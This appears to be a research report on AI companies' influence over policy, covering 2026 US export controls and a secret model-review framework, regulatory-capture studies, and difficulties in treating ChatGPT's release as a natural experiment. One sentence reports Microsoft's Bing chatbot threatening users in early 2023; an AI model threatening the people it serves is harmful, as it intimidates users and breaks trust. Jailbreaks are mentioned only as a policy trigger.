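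Officials and companies had never agreed on how bad a jailbreak must be to justify export controls. A source told Axios that a common scale might have prevented the controls altogether (*Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*). The Forum's new jailbreak rating framework would provide that scale, and if the government adopts it, officials will judge the companies' products on a scale the companies wrote.

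Anthropic made changes to meet the government's objections. Commerce first let it restore Mythos 5 to some undisclosed partners, then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Transformer called the decision "entirely arbitrary" and found it hard to tell whether the motive was safety or dislike of Anthropic. There is some basis for suspecting dislike. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company wanted to bar the military from using its products for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. But the government was also cautious about the next powerful model, which belonged to OpenAI.

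In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before the action against Anthropic, and the White House had previewed the model's abilities. Altman also spoke to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

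OpenAI complied. Altman told employees in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely on 9 July, about two weeks later, and Altman called the process "very productive" on television. The memo probably better reflects what he thought, since OpenAI needs officials' goodwill for its next model and so has a strong reason to praise them in public.

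The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release, but the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the arrangement is voluntary in name only. The order did not require OpenAI to wait, but the request came less than two weeks after Anthropic had lost two products in an afternoon. Altman had asked the Senate to require licences in 2023 and called prior approval disastrous in 2025. In 2026 his company went through something close to prior approval, with no law behind it, no published tests and no right of appeal.

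### A framework that three companies read in draft

OpenAI and Anthropic disliked the inconsistency of these reviews and hoped the framework promised in the June order would end it. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy in the White House, sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the three jointly submitted edits, according to the law blog Data Privacy and Security Insider.

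Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) summarises Politico's report that the companies asked to keep running A/B tests during development without government interference. These tests give different versions of a product to different groups of users and compare the results. Developers run them constantly, so a review that covered every trial version would slow down routine work. It would also close a loophole, because a powerful model in a large enough test is in practice already released. The final text is secret, so nobody outside can check how it treats such tests.

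Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* casts some doubt on this account. It reports that on 4 August, the day officials presented the framework, people familiar with the plans said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had "yet to see details" of it. They may have meant the final version. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* also reports that the three companies gave feedback on a draft before the deadline, so they probably did comment jointly.

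The finished document is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported some of its contents, based on accounts from people briefed on it. The document applies to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release.

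One reported rule would limit the access "employees" have to a model during the 30 days, which could burden the companies or protect them, depending on whose employees it covers. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes it to mean the developer's own staff, who often use a model long before the public does. That would constrain a company that relies on its newest model for research. But the order also requires safeguards against insider risk and theft of intellectual property while the government has a model, so the rule may be about government employees.

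Open models, which anyone can download, are exempt, according to three people familiar with the policy cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The three companies that commented on the draft sell top models that are closed, so they must go through a review that some of their competitors avoid. These companies are unlikely to have asked for the exemption. Officials told companies that the framework might later extend to open models, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026).

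The table sets the companies' known wishes against what happened.

| Subject | What companies wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Length of government access | 14 days, according to some in the industry | Up to 30 days, down from 90 in the May draft |
| Compulsory licensing | None; Sacks passed on fears that reviews would become compulsory | The order rules it out, as the May draft already did |
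| A/B tests during development | No government interference | Outsiders can't tell, because the final text is secret |
| Consistent reviews | A predictable process | A written framework with important terms undefined |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | To keep them available | The government forced their withdrawal for over two weeks |
| GPT-5.6 | A wide release | About two weeks of access for approved partners only |
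| Open models | No known request from the three companies | Exempt, at least for now |

The companies had some success with the June order, but little control over what the government did before the framework existed. Their influence over the list of approved partners was somewhere between the two. The government says it is keeping these names secret because it derived them from confidential customer lists submitted to the cyber director's office. The developers presumably submitted those lists, which would mean that they proposed who should get early access and officials decided.

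Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's idea for an independent regulator resembles a company's proposal more closely, but it is not known to be part of the framework. The regulator would be modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms police their own industry, and would give AI companies a significant say over safety reviews. The Straits Times notes that the plan's outline matches one from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had visited Washington in July, and that Bessent was responding partly to the industry's complaints about improvised reviews.

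### Complaints from those outside the room

The White House presented the framework to companies on 4 August and told them it would not publish the text. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among those present, along with "a variety of smaller companies". But a source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the room, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites a report that smaller and open-source developers were generally left out. A few small firms may have attended while most did not.

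Companies that have not seen the rules can't easily decide whether to volunteer for them. Semafor reported concern in the industry that firms left out of the briefing might not opt in, and Nolan found that even firms working with open models were unsure whether they could submit one. The exemption could hurt these firms if customers come to prefer models that look government-approved. Others think it will help companies trying to catch up, because they face fewer obstacles. Both effects are plausible, since a bank choosing a supplier might well care about a government review, while a start-up looking for a cheap model probably would not.

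Businesses that buy AI have a similar objection. *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (Rothrock, 2026) supports Protect Democracy's lawsuit. Rothrock heads Legion LegalTech, a small company that builds litigation software with AI. Legion had filed its own suit against the government on 23 June, and Protect Democracy uses that complaint as one of its sources for the ninety-minute deadline. Companies that sell models or build on them cannot plan well if a model may become unavailable for reasons that nobody has published.

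Researchers and advocacy groups object instead to the secrecy. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute said that if companies were building harmful capabilities, or governments were using them, "we wouldn't know". In June, officials had already reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main AI testing unit, to pause its public reports on models (Gizmodo). In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes regulation, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI, disliked the framework's place inside the national security apparatus.

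The best argument for confidentiality is that, as Campus Technology points out, a published test of hacking ability would give attackers a way to measure and improve their own models. A spy could also use the names of trusted partners to learn which companies hold an unreleased model. Developers have commercial reasons to keep their customers and release plans secret, and might not volunteer a model without some assurance of secrecy.

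These reasons don't obviously extend to the framework. The June order classifies the testing process but does not state that the framework is classified. In August a White House official seemed to accept this, telling Axios that "just because things are unclassified" the government need not "broadcast them to everyone". By the end of October the government had hardened its position, and in a letter to Protect Democracy it withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, saying that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Twenty-eight of the records identify trusted partners, and secrecy is easiest to defend for those. Another record is the framework, which would presumably be harmless with any sensitive passages blacked out, but the government said it could not release even part of it.

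The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal, which came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. No court is known to have ruled on the refusal, and the framework remains unpublished. However, the framework, or at least the system of approved partners, is evidently in use. The withheld emails to AI companies run from 25 June to 17 September, well after the framework's completion.

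### 2023 and 2026 compared

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Officials' early sight of models | Altman's private preview of GPT-4; no known notice of ChatGPT | White House preview of GPT-5.6; early government access to Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber |
| Companies' access to drafts | Seven companies negotiated the voluntary commitments | Three companies jointly submitted edits to the draft framework |
| Legal force | None for the commitments; a binding duty to report under Biden's order | None for the framework; binding export controls on two models |
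| Publicity | Commitments and order published in full | Order published; framework, threshold and partners secret |
| Models already in use | Mostly exempt | Two withdrawn |

Officials now see models early far more systematically than in 2023, when it depended on whom Altman happened to meet. By July 2026, OpenAI and Google had both shown models to the government before release. That gives officials knowledge of their own, so they should depend less on what a chief executive tells them. But the government did not give similar notice to Anthropic, which had an hour and a half to respond to the directive that took its products away.

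The companies' access to drafts changed less. A few leading developers again saw the text before anyone else, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all signed the commitments of July 2023. Those commitments were public, so critics could point out that a clause exempted existing models and that the fact sheet promised more than the text. Only participants have seen the 2026 framework, so the companies' influence on it will be harder to measure, even if it was no greater than in 2023.

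Republicans and much of the industry had considered the reporting duty in Biden's order an overreach. The duty covered attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and Axios suggests that the government might have handled the jailbreak in Anthropic's model more calmly if it had kept the duty. That is speculative, but the industry did end up with less predictable regulation than the duty it had disliked.

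The 2026 order also slightly resembles what Altman preferred at the 2023 hearing, a threshold based on what a model can do. Biden's order used computing power, while the 2026 order uses hacking ability. Mythos is enough to explain that choice, since officials were worried about one particular ability. An essay in Tech Policy Press argues for combining the two approaches, partly because fine-tuning after the main training can change what a model can do without using much more computing power. A public threshold for computing power at least lets outsiders see which models should be covered, which a classified test doesn't.

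On 29 September 2026 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies, as it had in July 2023. The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed an "Accord on Super Intelligence" with Trump. They promised to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team and an outside auditor check that monitoring, and put an independent board committee in charge of fixing problems. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission meanwhile opened an investigation into several leading AI companies, much as it had with OpenAI during the 2023 talks.

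The accord goes further than the commitments in some respects. It covers models in use, and it specifies that each company will hire its own auditor. The commitments did not say who would audit the technology, as O'Brien and Miller noted for the Associated Press in 2023. The accord is more tentative about future laws. The 2023 signatories said they would keep their promises until regulations replaced them. The accord says only that "it may make sense" to turn its steps into law, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

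On 3 December officials met the signatories to set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The 2023 commitments had no deadlines, which is one reason researchers later found it hard to tell whether anyone had kept them.

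## Studies of how much AI companies influence policy

Wang and colleagues checked whether companies kept the 2023 commitments by reading what the companies published. It is harder to measure how far companies shaped the rules themselves. Much of the evidence comes from reporters and leaked drafts, so it covers only the episodes that somebody investigated. A few researchers have been more systematic, using interviews, public comments to regulators and news coverage.

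### Seventeen interviews

In January and February 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews about US policy for their paper *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). They spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, grantmakers, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, including four European organisations. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The researchers showed interviewees a list of ways industry might influence policy, let them add to it, and asked which mattered most for AI.

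| Channel | What companies do | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby officials directly, including at private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund or employ researchers whose work reaches officials | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information, or release only what helps them | 9 |
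| Status | Benefit from officials' regard for technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Sponsor coverage and events, and cultivate journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Information overload | Submit more material than officials can assess | 1 |

Several of these channels could be seen in 2023. One think-tank executive worried that announcements such as the White House commitments in effect set the agenda for regulation, and Buchanan later said the administration had built its executive order on those commitments. Another interviewee cited how little OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4 as an example of information management.

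The counts do not measure how much policy each channel changed. The sample was small and not random, and people are more likely to name something on a list in front of them. Academic capture may also rank high because many interviewees worked in or near universities and saw it firsthand. Wei was a fellow at RAND, and Jeff Alstott, also at RAND, had circulated a licensing proposal in Congress the year before, so Wei was not a complete outsider to the debate.

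Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US AI policy, though many were uneasy about how much influence the companies had. Wei and colleagues also asked what AI regulation should achieve and got 14 goals, from preventing harm to promoting innovation. People who disagree about the goal will also disagree about whether industry has pushed policy away from it.

### Too little regulation or too much

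When critics accused OpenAI of seeking regulatory capture in 2023, they usually meant that licences would keep out competitors. Only three of the 17 interviews touched on companies using regulation to affect competition. One economist thought such barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. Most interviewees instead feared weak rules or none.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, sides with the critics, arguing that laws written in alarm at a new technology tend to entrench the largest companies, which are best organised to shape them. In Dickinson's view, older general laws on fraud, contracts and injuries can deal with most of the harms. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is also sceptical of a central regulator, but for a different reason. It argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules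 that shut out competitors, and that lawyers, teachers, doctors and others whose work AI threatens might press a regulator as hard as the industry would.

OpenAI's 2023 call for licensing was an exception to that history, but by 2025 Altman had turned against prior approval. Congress never passed a licensing law, so nobody can check whether one would have kept competitors out.

### What companies put in writing

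Before a US agency makes a binding rule, it usually has to publish a draft and consider comments from anyone who sends them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) used these comments to look for "information capture", in which companies gain an advantage by supplying large amounts of technical information.

The researchers found 40 dockets (the public files for proposed rules or requests for information) that dealt with AI and led to a government response such as a report or guidance. The dockets came from ten agencies and held 13,698 comments. After the researchers removed very short comments, near-identical campaign letters and files without usable text, 2,664 remained. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and tested its accuracy on documents they had marked by hand.

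Businesses cited fewer sources than any other type of commenter except individuals. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times, government bodies 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times. The gap was widest for scientific research, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses. Businesses mostly cited websites.

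Tran and colleagues also expected businesses to cite their own work more often than other commenters did, as food companies had in an earlier public health study, but they found no reliable difference. More than half of all commenters cited themselves at least once, but 38 organisations, only ten of them businesses, made 55% of the self-citations. The researchers conclude that public comments alone do not appear to be a means of information capture, and that any risk comes from a few organisations of various kinds that repeatedly cite themselves.

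This finding counts against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with studies, but citations are an imperfect measure of the information companies provide. A developer that tells an agency about its own unpublished safety tests provides information nobody else could, and may cite nothing. The business category also includes companies that don't develop AI. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited legal sources about three times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest that the two groups divide the work, with companies describing their experience and associations making the legal case.

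The result is broadly consistent with Wei's interviews, in which only one interviewee named information overload, the channel closest to what Tran and colleagues tested, while nine named information management. Researchers can't tell from comments what a company has left out. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, give the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened some users in early 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause.

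Casper and colleagues also argue that a company can gain from demanding more evidence than exists. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies delayed regulation for years by insisting that the science was unsettled. Tran and colleagues suspect the AI industry of such a tactic, which would help explain why it calls for evidence-based policy but cites so little evidence. But people can want good evidence without wanting delay, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that those who call for it are a diverse group. They report that five of the 17 people who wrote one prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had company ties that the article did not disclose.

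Arguments about safety can also weaken oversight. According to Tran and colleagues, Yew and Judge's *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) shows how technical claims about safety can steer governments towards voluntary standards that suit AI companies. OpenAI made a related argument in its 2022 white paper, that safety updates should not require a new conformity assessment. But Altman also cited the dangers of AI to argue for licences, so companies may use safety arguments to seek either more regulation or less.

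### Counting capture in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) give the most alarming assessment. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, they say that policymakers should treat the AI industry's influence as an emergency. They listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture, including lobbying, private meetings, event sponsorship and disregard for existing laws, and looked for them in 100 news articles. They had collected 25 of the articles themselves, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from the months around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They counted 249 instances, and found at least one in 89 of the articles.

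Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, so the figure does not mean that companies had captured policy in 89 cases. Many items on their list are things that companies do whether or not policy changes, such as exaggerating what a product can do. Others, such as breaking copyright law, need no influence over officials. The researchers also chose the Reuters articles partly by words in the headlines, including "OpenAI", "Google" and "CEO", which favoured stories about companies.

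The categories were also hard to apply. Two people read each article independently and picked exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. For 35 articles, their choices did not overlap at all. They then settled their differences by discussion, so the final numbers depend heavily on one team's judgement.

Wei and colleagues, by contrast, warned against declaring US policy captured while the debate was still going on. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because Wei and colleagues use "capture" only for industry influence that leads to a policy that harms the public. Timing may also explain part of it. In early 2024, donations came up as an important channel in only four interviews, and another interviewee expected them to become one. By 2026, Birhane and colleagues could point to a new political fund, backed by OpenAI's Greg Brockman among others, that had pledged tens of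 millions of dollars to promote policies friendly to the industry.

In both studies, much of the companies' influence came from shaping how people talk about AI. Agenda-setting ranked first in the interviews, and framing public debate was one of the two most common categories in the news articles. The justification Birhane and colleagues recorded most often was that regulation stifles innovation.

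### The test for regulatory capture

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss set a much higher standard of proof in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They define capture as regulation that industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directs away from the public interest and towards its own. They consider it "deeply insufficient" to show only that an industry benefits from a rule.

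They were arguing against a tradition going back to the economist George Stigler, who in the 1970s proposed inferring a regulation's purpose from who benefits. But almost every regulation benefits somebody, so a researcher who looks for winners will find them. *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013), Carpenter's own chapter in the book, lists reasons other than capture why a rule may match an industry's wishes. For example, officials may be representing a group that has a legitimate claim on them, or the industry and the public may want the same thing.

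Carpenter and Moss therefore ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

1. Give an account of the public interest that is specific enough for someone to show that it is wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry intended this and acted on it, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

The first requirement is particularly difficult to meet for AI. In an article that ProMarket republished, Carpenter suggests measuring the public interest by the intent of the laws that a legislature has passed. That works for an agency that carries out a detailed statute, but Congress had passed no such statute on frontier models when the White House negotiated the 2023 commitments. Europe now has one, the AI Act. Birhane and colleagues cite a complaint that the Act's code of practice for general-purpose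 models grew weaker with each draft, until its protections for human rights became optional. A researcher could compare those drafts with the Act, but would still have to show that companies caused the changes.

OpenAI's requests in Brussels show why the third requirement matters. OpenAI got much of the exemption it wanted for systems that only assist a human decision, but the Czech government had proposed something similar first. The American order of June 2026 is stronger evidence of influence, because the maximum review period fell from 90 days to 30 soon after the industry complained. To call that capture, someone would also have to show that the longer review would have served the public better. The industry argued that long reviews would help China, and anyone who accepts this would see the change as an improvement.

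Carpenter and Moss also distinguish between strong and weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a completely new system. Under weak capture, industry has made the rules worse, but they still do more good than harm. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is fairly common and think the usual remedy is to limit industry's influence, not to abolish the rules. By this standard, Biden's reporting duty could have been worth having even if companies had helped to set its threshold too high.

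### Comparing requests with results

Studies comparing comments with final rules in other fields have produced conflicting results, which Tran and colleagues summarise. Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that US agencies respond to comments and that businesses have a disproportionate effect on final rules. Large computer-based comparisons have found weak links at best between what commenters ask for and what the rules contain.

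A study by Alexander Love, published in 2026, may explain some of the difference. Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that the binding text did not change in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, especially those from well-funded groups. Love thinks they do this to build a record that will stand up to legal challenge while keeping their freedom to decide. An agency's citation of a company's comment is therefore poor evidence that the company changed the rule.

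The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan can be compared with what companies asked for, because the government invited public comments on it. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Jeloka and Yashiro, 2025) covers the technology industry, civil society and the plan. A coalition of labour, consumer and other groups has said that Big Tech interests wrote the plan. Even a close match between the plan and the companies' comments would not prove that by Carpenter's standard, because the administration had favoured light regulation from its first week.

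### What private briefings leave behind

Wei and colleagues chose interviews because most information about industry's influence is not public. Comments to federal agencies are the exception, since most agencies have to post them online. When some were missing, Tran and colleagues could request them under freedom of information law. A conversation at a dinner leaves no record to request if no one took notes.

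Public lobbying records show how much contact there was, but little of what people said. Wei and colleagues cite Public Citizen, a consumer group, which reported that the number of lobbyists working on AI issues in the United States rose by 120% from 2022 to 2023, and that industry had hired 85% of them. They also cite a count showing that 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission in 2023 were with industry. Neither figure shows what the lobbyists obtained. The American increase followed ChatGPT's release, but Congress was also holding hearings and drafting bills by then, which gave lobbyists more to work on.

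News coverage misses much of this activity too. Interviewees in 13 of Wei's 17 interviews named advocacy as an important channel of influence, yet Birhane and colleagues found lobbying in only 3% of their Reuters articles. They found it in 40% of the articles they had collected themselves, so such a count depends heavily on who chooses the articles.

The gap matters more if, as Wei and colleagues say, many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A study based only on comments and testimony would then misjudge what they wanted, as well as how hard they pushed for it.

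Private records don't always show more influence than public ones. According to TIME, for example, Sunak did most of the persuading when he met the heads of three AI companies in May 2023.

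## What the companies' involvement does to the natural experiment

Altman previewed GPT-4 to members of Congress in January 2023, OpenAI released the model in March, and Altman testified in the Senate in May. A briefing before a release, a release date chosen for political reasons, and lobbying after a release affect a before-and-after comparison in different ways. A critic who rejected the natural experiment because of company involvement in general would overlook these differences.

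### Briefings, timing and lobbying

Briefings before a release can lead governments to respond early, which spoils the baseline. Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025), in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies*, point out that the usual assumption of "no anticipation", taken literally, says only that the future cannot affect the past. Researchers are worried about something else, that a plan can have effects before anyone carries it out. The paper's example is Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Insurers in Pennsylvania seem to have changed their premiums after the state applied to expand the programme but before the federal government agreed. The application and the expansion are separate events, and each can have its own effect.

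A company's advance briefing about a model spoils the natural experiment's baseline only if somebody acts on it before the release. A senator who hears about GPT-4 in January and does nothing until April, after the release, leaves the baseline intact, though the briefing may well influence what the senator does in April.

A release is confounded as a natural experiment if the company timed or staged it with policy in mind. For example, a developer might hold back a model until just before a vote on AI rules, hoping to impress legislators. The vote would have taken place anyway, but on a timeline it would look like a response to the model. Counting later government actions more carefully would not help, because the political calendar caused both the release date and some of the actions.

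Lobbying prompted by a release is a mediator of the release's effect on policy. The release remains exogenous, and comparing policy before and after it can still measure its total effect. But that total includes the effect of the lobbying, so it doesn't show how governments would respond to a new model if its developer didn't lobby them.

How to classify a meeting depends on what caused it. OpenAI was already lobbying in Brussels and showing its products in Washington before ChatGPT, so some of its contact with officials in 2023 would have happened anyway. But it is hard to believe that 60 members of the House would have come to dinner with the head of a little-known research laboratory. Most of the increase in contact probably resulted from ChatGPT's success.

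### Splitting the response in two

Let Y(release, engagement) be the amount of policy that governments produce, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Y(0,0) is policy with neither a release nor engagement by the developer, and Y(1,1) is policy with both. Y(1,0) is what would happen if a company released the model and then stayed away from officials. The total effect has two parts:

Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)] + [Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)]

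The first bracket is the effect of the release alone, and the second is what engagement added to it.

In an invented example, governments take 4 policy actions per month before a model's release and 12 per month after it, so a simple comparison gives an effect of 8 per month. If previews of the model caused 1 of the 4 earlier actions, and company engagement after the release added 5 of the 12 later ones, the counts without the companies' involvement would be 3 and 7, and the effect would be 4 per month.

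| Quantity | Calculation | Actions a month |
|---|---|---|
| Simple before-and-after change | 12 − 4 | 8 |
| Y(0,0), the baseline without previews | 4 − 1 | 3 |
| Y(1,0), the release without engagement | 12 − 5 | 7 |
| Total effect | 12 − 3 | 9 |
| Effect of the release alone | 7 − 3 | 4 |
| Added by engagement | 12 − 7 | 5 |

The simple figure of 8 is slightly below the total effect and twice the effect of the release alone. *Bounds for Treatment Effects in the Presence of Anticipatory Behavior* (2021) gives the general rule for the baseline error. When anticipation has an effect in the same direction as the treatment, it biases the estimate towards zero, by an amount that depends on how many people anticipate the treatment and how strongly they react.

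The split also depends on which cause is added first. Suppose equally heavy lobbying without the release would have produced 2 extra actions a month, so Y(0,1) = 5. Adding the release to this lobbying would then account for 7 of the 9 actions, not 4. The numbers differ because lobbying works better once a famous product has made officials want to listen. Someone who says that engagement "caused" 5 actions is crediting it with all of the extra effect of combining the two.

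These numbers are counts of actions, which engagement increased. If the outcome is strictness, engagement can reduce it, which reverses the bias. Suppose that, on an invented ten-point scale, rules score 2 without a release, 7 after a release without engagement, and 5 after a release with engagement. The release alone would raise the score by 5, but engagement would lower it by 2, so the total effect is 3. A planner who relied on the total would underestimate how strict governments would be without the companies' involvement. The White House commitments may be a real example, since their scope clause excluded every model then on sale.

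Earlier lobbying can also distort the baseline for strictness. If companies had already softened the rules from 2 to 1 because they knew a release was coming, the observed change would be 4 instead of 3, and a simple comparison would overstate the total effect.

Even a random release would not reveal Y(1,0), because some of the causes of engagement also affect policy. Sunak invited the heads of three AI companies to Downing Street and asked them for access to their models. A prime minister who already wants to act on AI is more likely both to meet developers and to announce a policy afterwards. Comparing governments that met developers with governments that did not would therefore overstate the companies' influence, because some of the difference would be due to the leaders' prior interest in AI.

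### What economists assume about ChatGPT

ChatGPT came out everywhere on the same day, so economists who use its release as a shock usually compare groups that it affected more with groups that it affected less, rather than simply comparing outcomes before and after. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) does this with occupations, and *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* does it with courses in which a chatbot could do more or less of a student's work. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the less exposed group from the change in the more exposed one, which removes the effect of anything that changed both groups equally.

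*Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) applied the idea to the stock market, ranking listed American companies by how much of the work their employees do could be sped up by tools like ChatGPT. In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, shares in the more exposed companies outperformed the others by more than 0.4 percentage points a day.

Such studies make three main assumptions: nobody in the study acted on advance knowledge of the release, the two groups would have followed parallel trends without it, and the release did not affect the comparison group. Yakura and colleagues consider the last the hardest to meet in their study of podcasts, because ChatGPT might change all language, not just the words it uses unusually often.

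Studies of translators' earnings or students' grades need only assume that OpenAI didn't choose 30 November with those outcomes in mind, and nobody has reason to suspect it did. OpenAI could still have cared about AI policy. The assumption therefore doesn't automatically hold for studies of legislators, whose decisions OpenAI had been trying to influence since at least June.

The assumptions can also fail in studies that have nothing to do with policy. *AI and Jobs* (2023), a study of online freelancers, found no significant differences in trends before the release, which is reassuring. It also found that the loss of translation work grew over time, especially after March 2023, and suggested that employers needed time to judge whether ChatGPT could replace translators. But GPT-4 came out that month, so this second treatment may explain some of the growth. *The Innovation Tax* counts banks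 as treated if they mention generative AI in their official filings after the start of 2023. Although the banks had no control over OpenAI's release, they chose what to write in their filings.

*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) contains the most useful warning for anyone counting policies, because it shows that an apparent effect of ChatGPT's release can be indistinguishable from ordinary drift. The study estimated how activity in online communities changed when ChatGPT came out, then repeated the calculation for 66 earlier dates on which nothing relevant had happened. For communities where people look for information, the estimate at the real launch was +0.050 on a logarithmic scale, well within the range of −0.133 to +0.093 found at the earlier dates.

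A researcher could run the same check on AI policy by pretending that ChatGPT came out earlier, for example in November 2020. The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act and China's rules on recommendation algorithms both came the following year, so the false release would seem to have had a considerable effect. The rise in 2023 may still be larger than the earlier drift, but a researcher should measure that drift before crediting ChatGPT with the whole rise.

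### Besley and Case on policies with causes

The economists Besley and Case (2000), in *Unnatural Experiments?*, raised a more basic objection to the many studies that estimate a law's effect by comparing American states that adopted it with states that did not. If policymaking is "purposeful action", as Besley and Case put it, a state's reasons for adopting a law may also affect the outcome being studied. Their example is workers' compensation, which pays people injured at work. A state might raise the payments because its economy is booming, and the boom would also affect jobs and wages.

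Besley and Case contrasted difference-in-differences with instrumental variables. In the second method, a researcher looks for something that influences the law but has no other connection with the outcome, and uses only the changes in the law that come from it. Besley and Case used political variables for this purpose. A later paper, *Can Policy Changes Be Treated as Natural Experiments?*, similarly used the timing of state legislative elections to study taxes on cigarettes and beer, and found sizable differences from the conventional estimates for both products.

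Policy is the cause in these studies and the result in the ChatGPT case, but the objection still applies because a release is also a purposeful action, taken by a company with an interest in the laws that may follow. An instrument for GPT-4's release would be an accident that changed the release date without affecting governments in any other way, such as a late delivery of chips, but no such accident is known.

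The objection applies even more directly to studies of how the 2023 policies affected the companies, because OpenAI helped negotiate the White House commitments.

### ChatGPT and GPT-4 separately

ChatGPT does well on anticipation and timing, since no known record shows that OpenAI briefed a government about it before its release. Piccininni and colleagues say there is no point in separating the plan from the treatment when no time passes between them, or when the treatment is an event such as a virus outbreak. ChatGPT's release was close to such a case, at least for officials.

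*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, suggests that the United States was "perhaps anticipating the release of ChatGPT" when it restricted chip exports to China in October 2022. This is hard to believe, because OpenAI itself expected little from the product. American officials may well have expected large AI models to become important without preparing for a chatbot. In that case, the general progress of AI would be a confounder.

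There is also no sign that OpenAI chose ChatGPT's release date for political reasons, and a modest demo would have been an odd way to influence legislators. The main difficulties in treating the release as a natural experiment are the lobbying that followed and GPT-4's release 104 days later. Italy's order, China's draft rules and everything the White House did with the companies came after both releases. By February 2023, Chinese authorities had given instructions to keep ChatGPT off the platforms of Tencent and Ant Group. This is one of the few known government actions that GPT-4 cannot have caused. Stock markets can react within two weeks, before lobbying has had much effect, but governments seldom act that quickly.

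GPT-4's release is a worse natural experiment than ChatGPT's because many people knew it was coming, and Altman had told some members of Congress about it. But no known policy action between January and mid-March resulted from that preview, so it probably distorts a count of policy actions only slightly.

OpenAI could also have acted on its own advance knowledge. Its *GPT-4 System Card* reports that the company had been planning the model's release since early August 2022, before it sent its white paper to EU officials. It may have asked for lighter rules on general-purpose systems partly with GPT-4 in mind, which would be anticipation even if the officials knew nothing. But the French proposal of May 2022 is enough to explain the requests, and OpenAI had first gone to Brussels before August.

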